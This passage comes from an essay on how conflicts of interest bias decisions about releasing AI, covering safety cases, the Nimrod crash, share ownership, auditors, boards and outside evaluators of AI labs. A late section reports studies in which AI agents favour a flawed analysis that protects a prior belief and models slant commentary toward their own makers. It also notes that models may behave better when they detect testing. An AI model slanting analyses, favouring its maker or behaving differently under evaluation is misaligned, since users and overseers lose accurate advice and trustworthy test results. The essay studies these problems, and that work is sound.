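But his conclusion doesn't depend on these claims. A sincere leader can be wrong, and his successor may not be sincere. Outsiders also can't reliably tell whether they are dealing with a cynic, a believer who would respond to evidence, or a believer who wouldn't. If a company's leader has the final say on a launch, the public is relying on him to be the kind of believer who responds to evidence, and on the evidence reaching him in time. Someone else with the power to stop the launch could help in all three cases.

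That person could also be wrong. An official might block a useful system because the public would blame her for an accident but not for a delay, or approve a dangerous one to stay ahead of China. She would probably know less about the system than the company. Karpf's argument therefore shows only that a leader's good faith isn't enough reason to leave the decision to him, not that governments would decide better. AI leaders seem to accept this about each other, since none of the rivals Cowen describes would be satisfied to hear that another one meant well.

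## Changing how leaders reason and what they stand to gain

Taking a decision away from a sincere but biased leader is drastic, and whoever makes it instead may be biased too. A milder approach is to leave the leader in charge and try to change either how she reasons or what she stands to gain.

Telling a leader about the bias would be the simplest way to change how she reasons, but it doesn't seem to work. When Babcock and colleagues warned participants in their mock lawsuit about self-serving predictions, the two sides' predictions stayed just as far apart and the participants settled no more often. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

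### Making people argue against themselves

Asking people to imagine the opposite result works better. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested this in two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In the first, people with firm views on capital punishment read research about whether it deters murder. People who read such research usually find fault with the studies that contradict them and become more certain of their views.

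Telling some participants to be as fair as possible made little difference. Others had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had supported the other side, and this removed the bias. The two experiments had only 150 participants in total, but the method is easy to copy. The head of an AI company who is pleased with a safety test could ask whether she would trust the same test if it had shown that the model was dangerous.

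Babcock and colleagues then tried a similar method on 49 pairs of MBA students negotiating the lawsuit. In 23 pairs, the students read that people often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and had to list theirs before negotiating. One of these pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the 26 pairs who made no list. The gap between the two sides' predictions was more than three-quarters smaller in the pairs who made lists, at $4,676, and their legal costs were half as high. The instructions also contained a warning about bias, but warnings alone had had no effect in the past, so the list probably caused the improvement.

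Later results are less encouraging. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, Stark and Milyavsky (2019) gave a similar exercise to half of 468 law students from twelve American law schools. Listing weaknesses made the students' predictions of the court's decision less biased, but not their judgments of a fair settlement.

Listing the weaknesses in her safety plan might help the leader of an AI company predict whether a model will misbehave. Whether it is right to expose the public to that risk is more like a question of fairness, and she could list every weakness and still feel entitled to go ahead.

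Stark and Milyavsky also report that other researchers tried the method on practising lawyers with real cases and couldn't reproduce the benefit. Those researchers suspected that people with more invested in a case are harder to correct. Paying for accuracy doesn't seem to help much either, since Engel and Glockner offered participants €100 for correctly predicting a court's ruling and found just as much bias. Considering the opposite takes almost no effort, so leaders may as well do it, but the evidence that it works is weakest for people like them.

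### Having to explain oneself

Another approach is to make people justify their decisions to somebody else. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and found that having to justify decisions makes people more self-critical only under special conditions. People must learn before they form an opinion that they will have to explain themselves, and they must not know what their audience thinks. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached their decision, not only the result.

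People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to say it, and people who have already committed themselves mostly think of better defences for what they have done. In an earlier experiment of Tetlock's, people who read evidence from a murder case gave too much weight to whatever came first, unless they knew from the start that they would have to justify their verdict. Telling them only after they had read the evidence did not prevent the error.

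A chief executive usually explains a launch to directors and investors whose hopes she knows well, often after she has announced a date. This is close to the worst arrangement. It would be better to tell her, before any test results arrive, that she will have to explain her decision to informed people whose views she can't guess.

Even this may not work on practised persuaders. Julian Christensen and Donald Moynihan ran experiments in which politicians and members of the public interpreted information about policies. When politicians had to justify their answers, they relied more on their existing attitudes and less on the information, so they made more mistakes. Measures against bias worked less well on them than on the public. Earlier experiments had found that Danish politicians were about as biased as ordinary voters, so the two groups may differ in how they respond to these measures.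 Politicians, like AI leaders, defend their positions as part of their job, and being asked for reasons may prompt them to do so.

Leaders can also invite criticism before they decide. Many organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan, whatever that person really thinks. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared this with having a group member who actually disagreed. The real dissenter led people to think of more original ideas, while a devil's advocate could even lead them to think of more support for their original view, perhaps because they felt they had now heard the other side. However, Nemeth measured what people thought of, not how well they decided.

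A company can easily appoint a devil's advocate, but it can't order anyone to disagree sincerely, so it has to hire people who do and keep them. OceanGate dismissed two such people, its directors of marine operations and of engineering.

### Why a safety case invites motivated reasoning

AI companies increasingly plan to justify launches with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Writing the argument down should make it easier for others to find mistakes, but the author starts from the conclusion that the system is safe enough.

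*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes building a safety case as an example of motivated reasoning, because developers may set out to show that their system is safe instead of asking whether it is. For example, a developer who wants to show that a model can't help hackers might test it on tasks that are unlikely to bring out its hacking ability. The conclusion could then be wrong even though every reported result was accurate.

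Small errors of this kind matter because a safety case has many parts. Barrett and colleagues looked at a fragment of an argument about hacking, with seven components that all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the fragment's conclusion, a company would have to be about 99.3% confident in each component, assuming that they are independent:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

Suppose that wishful thinking has raised the developers' confidence in each component to 99.3%, when 95% would be right. Nobody would notice such a small exaggeration in any one component. But the correct confidence in the conclusion would be

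0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70

or 70%. A full safety case would have many more components than seven.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers make the best safety case they can and that other people look for flaws in it. The developers first challenge their own argument, for instance with a "pre-mortem", in which everyone assumes that the safety case has failed and suggests the most likely reason. Colleagues who didn't help write it then look for more flaws, followed by outsiders. After each round, the developers have to answer the objections or record them as remaining doubts. As evidence that fresh reviewers help, Barrett and colleagues cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved thought it helped that the reviewers had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

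They compare the method to a trial, where the biases of the defence and the prosecution largely cancel out. This seems too hopeful for an AI company. The developers know the model much better than their critics do and have more time to prepare, and a critic from inside the company may own its shares. In the lawsuit experiments, two people with opposite biases often failed to agree. A court has a judge to settle such disagreements, but at an AI company the chief executive will probably settle them, and she is the person whose bias the method was supposed to correct.

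### The Nimrod that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. It exploded minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most probably reached a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that had no fire suppression system.

BAE Systems, whose predecessor companies had designed the Nimrod and its modifications, did most of the work on the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005, and a team at the Ministry of Defence finished it. QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

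The people who wrote the safety case generally assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open", including the one that probably destroyed XV230. The ministry's team later rated that hazard as tolerable. QinetiQ approved the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. In November 2004, during the work, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been treated as a warning.

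Some people were insincere. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had deliberately not told its customer how many hazards remained open. But this deception worked partly because the customer already expected good news. His later speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), described a culture that rewarded conformity over awkward questions. He said he was a great believer in having a "Mr Awkward at the back of the room".

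Self-interest probably explains only part of this. The ministry was going through years of cuts and reorganisation, and a tired official can approve a long report without wanting any particular answer. Thirty years of flying was also some evidence of safety, though it was weak because the aircraft was ageing and modifications had created new dangers.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that military safety cases tended to become self-fulfilling prophecies, because the people writing them argued that the equipment was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. He had recommended calling them "risk cases", and he wanted the people who flew and maintained the aircraft to help write them. Hardly anyone at the Nimrods' home base had known the safety case existed, although the crews there knew the aircraft best and had the strongest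 personal reasons to find its faults.

Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable, and recommended that the armed forces and their regulator write them in-house. For the air force, that meant taking the work away from the manufacturer, so it doesn't follow that AI companies, which are the manufacturers, should write their own.

### Declaring an interest, or not knowing it

If better reasoning isn't enough, one can try to deal with the interest itself. The usual first step is to disclose it, so that listeners can discount what they hear. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore reported an experiment in which people guessed the value of coins in a jar they had seen only briefly and from a distance, with advice from someone who had studied it up close.

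Advisers suggested about $16 on average when they earned more if the other person's guess was accurate, about $20 when they earned more if it was too high, and about $24 when they also knew that the other person would learn about this incentive. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough, and disclosure left them worse off. Some advisers may have exaggerated because they expected to be discounted, and others may have felt that exaggerating was acceptable once the listener had been warned.

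Disclosure can still help when advisers are able to avoid a conflict of interest. Later research by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that such advisers often avoided the conflict when they would otherwise have had to disclose it. But the head of an AI company can hardly avoid hers. The public already knows that she profits from AI, and wouldn't learn from another announcement how much to discount her views on safety.

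A more promising idea is to have people judge the evidence before they know which answer benefits them. In the commission experiments of Gneezy and colleagues, advisers gave less biased advice if they evaluated the investments before learning about their commission. Silvia Saccardo and Marta Serra-Garcia (2023) tested whether people would choose this protection for themselves, in experiments with more than 9,000 participants. About 30% preferred conditions that made it harder to distort their own beliefs, while more than 40% preferred conditions that made it easier, even when this cost them something.

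The protection also worked mainly for people who had wanted it, so it may do little for a reluctant executive on whom it is imposed. It would also be hard to apply to a founder, who can't forget that she owns the company.

Her staff could still judge some evidence without knowing whom it would help. A company could mix records of its own model's behaviour with records of its rivals' models, remove the names, and restore them only after reviewers had said how worrying each record was. Some reviewers would recognise their own model's style, and they could judge only the evidence somebody had chosen to show them. But the method would prevent at least the simplest kind of favouritism, in which people excuse in their own model what would alarm them in a rival's.

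### Should people who judge safety own shares?

In late 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. He wrote that he would try to arrange his life so that he could comfortably afford to leave or to see his shares lose value. A critic asked why he would take shares at all. The critic thought that if someone's job is to help judge whether a model is safe, a basic precaution is to make sure they won't lose a fortune by finding it unsafe.

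An Anthropic employee who owned shares replied that they hardly affected his judgement. He said he didn't notice them influencing him when he argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, and he wasn't sure he had ever thought about them at those times. Someone else answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not thinking about money is poor evidence that it has no effect.

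The second person was right about this. According to Kunda, people don't notice that a different wish would have led them to search their memories differently. An employee would therefore report feeling no influence from his shares whether or not they had influenced him, so his report doesn't show whether he was biased. The employee accepted that outsiders had reason to doubt him.

He also argued, more convincingly, that other influences were much stronger, such as his social circle, his secure and prestigious job, and not wanting to hurt people's feelings. This is plausible, and selling his shares would change none of it. But it isn't a reason to keep them, because a company can remove a financial interest by changing a contract, which is easier than replacing an employee's friends.

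Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and pointed out that it was worst among the company's leaders, who have the most shares and the most influence. He also distinguished two problems that are easy to confuse. Shares might bias what a person believes about safety, or they might give a person who sees the danger clearly a selfish reason to go ahead anyway.

His reasons for accepting the shares were the good he could do by donating the money, his own security, his freedom to choose later work and the possibility of having children. He decided to accept them for now and keep reconsidering. He deserves credit for being open about the selfish reasons, though disclosing an interest doesn't remove it.

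A company could avoid much of the problem by replacing safety staff's shares with the same amount in cash. Simply removing the shares, which make up a large part of total pay, would be a big pay cut for them, and talented people might choose to work on making models more capable instead. A launch wouldn't increase the value of cash that staff had already received, though cash isn't perfectly neutral, because they could still lose their jobs by annoying people.

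Some people in the discussion saw an advantage in owning shares. An employee who argues for a costly delay can tell colleagues that it will hurt him as much as them, which may make him more persuasive. This could well be true inside the company, but it would do little to reassure the public, who can't see those arguments.

Others prefer pledges to donate. The employee who felt that his shares didn't influence him had made a legally binding pledge to give half of them to charity. According to another participant, Anthropic matches share donations three to one for relatively early employees, on up to half of their holding, and one to one for later employees, on up to a quarter.

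Such a pledge may not reduce the conflict. Suppose an early employee owns shares worth $10 million and pledges half. With the match, charities will receive $20 million in shares, and the employee keeps $5 million. If a delayed launch then cuts the share price by 20%, the employee personally loses $1 million, instead of $2 million without the pledge, but the charities lose $4 million. An employee who cares mostly about himself now has less reason to oppose the delay. One who cares as much about the charities as about himself has more reason, because the combined loss is $5 million instead of $2 million.

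The second employee's motive is better, but it may bias him just as much. The bias may even be harder to notice, since people are less suspicious of a wish to do good than of a wish to be rich.

The same applies to the 80% pledges of Anthropic's founders. If a $14 billion stake fell by 10%, the founder would bear $280 million of the loss and the intended charities $1.12 billion. The founders can also revoke their pledges, so none of them can rely on a pledge to hold if they later change their mind.

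None of the experiments shows how much owning shares affects the judgment of people with long careers and strong convictions. To find out, a company could randomly assign new safety staff to receive either cash or shares of equal value, and later compare how the two groups rate the same test results. This would cost little by the standards of the industry.

### Asking an adviser that owns nothing

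Two papers from 2026 suggest that a leader who asks an AI system to check her reasoning shouldn't expect it to be neutral, even though it doesn't own shares or hope for promotion.

Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four AI agents invented medical records and asked whether alcohol or, in other runs, Covid-19 vaccination caused throat cancer. The numbers were identical in both versions, and in these invented records the exposure did raise the risk. All four agents had earlier rated alcohol as the more likely cause. An analyst could hide the effect by wrongly adjusting for medical visits and medication recorded after the exposure. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred an analysis with this mistake in 66% of the vaccine runs and 6% of the alcohol runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

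Yang tested whether the agents had some reason to analyse vaccines differently by giving them a second set of records, in which the exposure was harmless and the same mistake would make it look dangerous. This time, two of the agents sometimes preferred the mistaken analysis for alcohol, but none did for vaccines. The agents seem to have favoured whichever method gave the expected answer.

Yang calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, but uses the term to mean protecting an existing belief, which doesn't require wanting anything. The agents are perhaps closer to Anna, who doubted a safety test because she already thought the model was safe. An AI adviser could mislead a leader in the same way if training gave it a firm view about AI risk, in either direction, though Yang didn't test that subject. Clearer instructions helped. When Yang specified the question and pointed out which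 records came after the exposure, one agent, GLM-5.2, found the vaccine effect in 46% of runs instead of 12%. It found the alcohol effect every time.

An AI adviser may also favour the company that made it. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other AI models then graded how favourable each answer was. Finke and Casper adjusted for how bad each story was and how favourable each model was in general, then checked whether models were especially favourable to their own makers.

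Finke and Casper found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were biased toward their own makers. The effects were 0.15, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.04 respectively, on a scale where 1 would mean complete praise for the model's own maker and complete condemnation of everyone else. They found no such effect for Google, Meta or Alibaba, and they couldn't tell whether the other four companies had intended the bias.

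These effects are mostly small, and a user cannot see them in a single conversation. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 read about a customer who had waited more than a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem, and advised the user not to change anything significant. That might be sensible advice, and the bias appears only when one compares many such answers with the model's answers about other companies. For all four companies whose models showed an effect, the newest model was the least biased, which could mean that the problem is shrinking or that newer models are better at recognising a test.

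The head of an AI company would most naturally consult her own company's model, but that is the wrong choice if the model plays down the company's faults. She could instead use a competitor's model and remove the company names. Finke and Casper had models grade answers without identifying who had made the model behind each one, and the grades showed no sign of favouring the graders' own makers. But nobody ran the grading with the names included, so this doesn't prove that hiding them helped.

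Consulting many AI advisers at once is less useful than it sounds. Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of a small OpenAI model play experts from various fields and estimate how likely certain objections to a safety case were to hold. The panel estimated a 67% chance that developers would have incentives not to shut a system down, and a 66% chance that evaluators would bias their tests under pressure. These estimates changed little over ten repetitions, so the method is consistent. But copies of one model share its errors, so their agreement doesn't show that the estimates are right.

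AI advisers could still be useful for dull work that people skip, such as reading every page of reports like the ones QinetiQ approved without reading. They could also list objections that employees might withhold for fear of losing their jobs. But the leader would still choose which documents the adviser saw and how to phrase the question. She could ask ten times and remember only the answer she liked, unless the company kept every answer where other people could read it.

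## Judgement by people who do not share the stake

A leader who only asks for advice still controls the outcome. It might be better for someone who gains nothing from a launch to judge the evidence. Accountants, company boards and regulators have long done similar work, so there is some evidence of when this helps.

It doesn't help if the judge is independent only in name, as QinetiQ was when it approved the Nimrod safety case.

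Most obviously, a judge can depend on the company for pay, and she may lose the next contract if her verdict is harsh. She may also depend on it for information, and a fair judge who sees only the reassuring half of the test results will honestly report that they are reassuring. And if she finds a danger but can't publish it or stop the launch, her finding may change nothing unless someone else acts on it.

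Who appoints the judge also matters, even if every candidate is honest. Suppose the true risk from a model is 10%, and four competent evaluators would put it at 4%, 8%, 12% and 16%. If the company knows roughly who is lenient and hires the most lenient one, the public will read an honest estimate of 4%. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that here the company picks the most optimistic judge.

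### Auditors who take their client's side

Company audits are the best-known case. Auditors are supposed to protect shareholders, but the companies they audit hire them, pay them and can fire them, as Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein (1997) point out in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether professionals can judge a client's accounts fairly, using 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms. The auditors read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half of them imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

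The difference is modest, but the client was imaginary and nobody had to face it afterwards. The auditors also had reasons to be on their guard, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after the Enron scandal, and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". However, when they worked out their own figures for the same cases, the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant.

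In a second experiment, 112 volunteers worked in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each. They all read the same information about a company for sale. After advising their clients, the advisers privately estimated what the company was really worth. They earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of the figure eight professors had given, which was $14 million. On average, the sellers' advisers said $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers said $9.8 million.

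The advisers had a reason to be accurate, so they probably believed their biased figures. They also had little idea how biased they were. Buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'.

Some advisers received a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped for future business from the client. These differences had no clear effect on their private estimates. In a third experiment, every adviser received a fixed fee, but only some chatted with their client beforehand to get to know them. The two sides' advisers again disagreed, by about $5 million, and chatting had no clear effect.

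These results suggest that being on someone's side is enough to bias a person, much as Spamann found with law students. Cutting an evaluator's financial tie to an AI company may therefore leave her biased if she still thinks of the company as her client. But the experiment can't show that money doesn't matter, because each payment scheme covered fewer than 20 advisers and involved only a few dollars, far less than an accounting firm would lose if its largest client left.

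Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals "moral seduction", because the professionals often don't notice how far it has gone. If that is right, threatening auditors with prison will do less good than one would hope, since they can't choose to stop doing something they are unaware of.

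### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The obvious remedy is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own examiners. Governments have rarely tried it. After Enron, three former heads of the American financial regulator asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, and Congress declined.

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, factories likely to pollute heavily had to commission an environmental audit every year. The factory chose and paid an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports, and nobody could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that typically cost around 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

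Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try something else. They studied 473 factories for two years, leaving 240 under the old system and randomly choosing 233 for a new one with four parts:

1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory, and the factory had to accept it.
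2. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

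A 20% chance of a recheck is a stronger threat than it sounds. If each visit has an independent 20% chance, an auditor who invents the readings on ten visits will face at least one recheck with a probability of

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

or 89%.

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges remeasure pollution at some of the factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

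The regulator learned almost nothing from these reports. Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, 56% of the factories with a clean report (52 of every 93) were over the limit, only slightly below the 59% the regulator could have assumed without any report.

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported higher pollution at the factories in the new system. The improvement therefore came from the new system rather than from better auditors.

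About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest factories had improved most. They had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about one factory in ten.

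The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues think the changes work together. For example, rechecks help less if a factory can still hire an auditor known for leniency. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

Many of these auditors were presumably lying, since people know when they haven't taken a measurement. The trial is therefore better evidence about dishonest examiners than about sincere but biased ones. A recheck would catch both, though, because it compares the auditor's reading with a new one from the same chimney, whatever the auditor believed.

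### What AI companies could copy

Someone outside an AI company could choose its evaluators and pay them from a fund the whole industry contributes to. Nobody has to understand alignment to set this up. Random assignment would make less difference than it did in Gujarat, where there were at least 34 audit firms to choose from, because only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model well.

Rechecks would work for plain facts. A second team could check whether the company ran the tests it reported, or whether its monitoring covers everywhere the model runs. It could also count the incidents in a random month of the company's logs and compare its total with the first team's.

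It is much harder to recheck whether a model is aligned. The engineering colleges could return to the same boiler, take the same reading and compare it with a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. There is no comparable instrument for measuring alignment, and no agreed limit. Two teams may reach the same verdict because they share a bad method, and paying evaluators for agreeing with each other could make this worse, since each would try to guess the other's verdict.

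Factories in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run their filters that day. AI models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested, and may behave better when they can. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one reason why examining a finished model shortly before its release isn't enough. Another is that a model can do serious damage inside the company long before then, and a third is that safety depends on how the company runs its models as well as on the models themselves.

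Apollo concludes that evaluators should work inside the company, with an employee's access. The argument is sound within its limits, but Apollo has been preparing to become such an evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion too.

### Boards that can dismiss the chief executive

Directors, unlike auditors, can replace the person in charge. After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and new stock exchange rules made American boards more independent. Most listed companies had to have a majority of directors without significant ties to the company.

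Suman Banerjee, Mark Humphery-Jenner and Vikram Nanda used this change in a 2015 study. Like Malmendier and Tate, they identified overconfident chief executives by how long the executives held their stock options. After the reforms, these executives invested less, took fewer risks and made better acquisitions. Their companies also became more profitable and more valuable. Overconfident executives whose companies had already met the new standards didn't change in this way, so general caution after the scandals probably doesn't explain the results.

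This is encouraging, though the reforms also tightened financial controls, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the new directors. The improvements also benefited shareholders. A board that represents shareholders has good reason to restrain an executive who wastes their money, but less reason to restrain one who makes them rich by risking other people's lives.

OpenAI tried to solve that problem by putting a nonprofit board in charge. In November 2023, three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI, and the other three held no shares in it. The board's legal duty was to the mission of making AI benefit humanity, not to investors. On 17 November the three outside directors and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

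The board was fairly independent in pay and appointment, but it seems to have depended on management for information. Helen Toner, one of the outside directors, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The board also had less power in practice than it had formally. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars, offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them had expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion. Sutskever changed sides, and Altman returned within five days. Only one of the directors who had dismissed him kept a seat.

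A law firm that investigated for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the directors had dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because they were worried about the safety of a product, so this was not simply a case of a safety board losing to money. The directors also explained their decision badly, and employees could sincerely have believed that the board was wrecking the company for no good reason. Still, a board that can legally dismiss a chief executive may not be able to keep him out if the staff and the computing power would go with him.

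OpenAI has since changed its structure. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured terms that let a safety committee of the foundation's board halt the release of a model. But the foundation owns a huge stake in the company, so it still has a financial reason not to halt a release.

Anthropic divides control differently, between a trust and its founders. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and the trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. The founders' special share gives them a majority of the votes on almost everything else. According to the company's October 2026 filing, the founders lose that control once fewer than three of them have been left in their holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

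The trustees are thus better placed than most to judge without a stake, and the founders' extra votes don't help them elect the directors whom the trust chooses. But the trust's power is indirect, because trustees choose directors, who can then choose the chief executive. Neither group sees a worrying test result unless somebody shows it to them. The trust also hasn't yet faced a public crisis like OpenAI's. If its directors dismissed Amodei, the employees, most of whom own shares, might leave with him.

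### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

A government regulator doesn't need the company's goodwill to survive, but it can have its own conflict of interest. From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety, so a strict safety ruling could look like a failure to promote it.

Critics thought the Atomic Energy Commission was putting promotion ahead of regulation. In the early 1970s, hearings on reactors' emergency cooling systems revealed that the commission had played down doubts held by some of its own experts. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission. It gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and development to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

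The split removed the formal conflict but did not change how people thought, since much of the old regulatory staff moved to the new commission. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, a presidential commission investigated and found signs that the old promotional outlook still influenced the regulators.

Others complain that a body which only regulates becomes too cautious. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its mission so that it wouldn't needlessly limit the benefits of nuclear energy. Separating the two jobs lets the public see who is arguing for what, though it doesn't produce a neutral judge.

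American AI policy shares some of the old commission's problem. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center was both to test models for security risks and to help protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation.

### Who examines AI companies now

Most outside examination of frontier AI companies is still voluntary, and the nonprofit METR does much of it. METR is funded by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the frontier ones, and it says it will disclose any conflicts it can't remove. But it accepts large amounts of free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its research. An evaluator who annoyed every company might find her work much harder, though free use isn't quite the same as payment.

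OpenAI chose METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI could remove information before publication. The investigators said they had noted every removal that was important to their conclusions.

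OpenAI also decided what they should examine. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to study only 7 to 13 July, while Redwood Research (2026) gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Either way, they examined how the agents had behaved and cooperated, and OpenAI wrote the full account of what happened before and after. They produced 91 pages from six days on site, but had no power to make OpenAI act on their findings.

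Finding out why the agents behaved as they did would take much more. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators would need to run the models themselves and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, someone would also retrain a model without parts of that data to see what changed.

Some critics compared OpenAI's terms unfavourably with the access that the NTSB gets after a plane crash. The NTSB can't ground aircraft or change the rules. It makes recommendations, and other agencies decide whether to act on them. But the law lets it demand evidence, and the airline doesn't choose the investigator or the question. This suggests that an examiner may not need the power to stop a company, as long as someone with that power pays attention to the findings.

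Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI by letting in *embedded evaluators*, outside examiners with continuing, employee-like access to its systems and processes. Amodei promised this in September 2026. The evaluators' wide brief includes checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments and assessing how it trains its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

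Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic can still insist on redactions.

The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had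 between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers, which is a good reason if the evidence would have shown them how to go faster. METR was at least allowed to say that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's reading of it, as they would otherwise have to trust Anthropic's.

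There is some reason to trust METR's willingness to disagree. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI speeding up AI research, and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." An auditor in Gujarat who wrote that about a client would soon have lost the client. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the models, which METR thought was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

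Anthropic has also chosen the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation. It adds that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture is in a much more awkward position than METR because it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and since December 2025 it has had a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to its clients. If it found that Claude was unsafe, it would be criticising a product it helps to sell.

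These evaluators can stop a launch only by publishing something that persuades Anthropic, its customers or a government to stop it. Anthropic gave them access voluntarily, so it could presumably withdraw that access.

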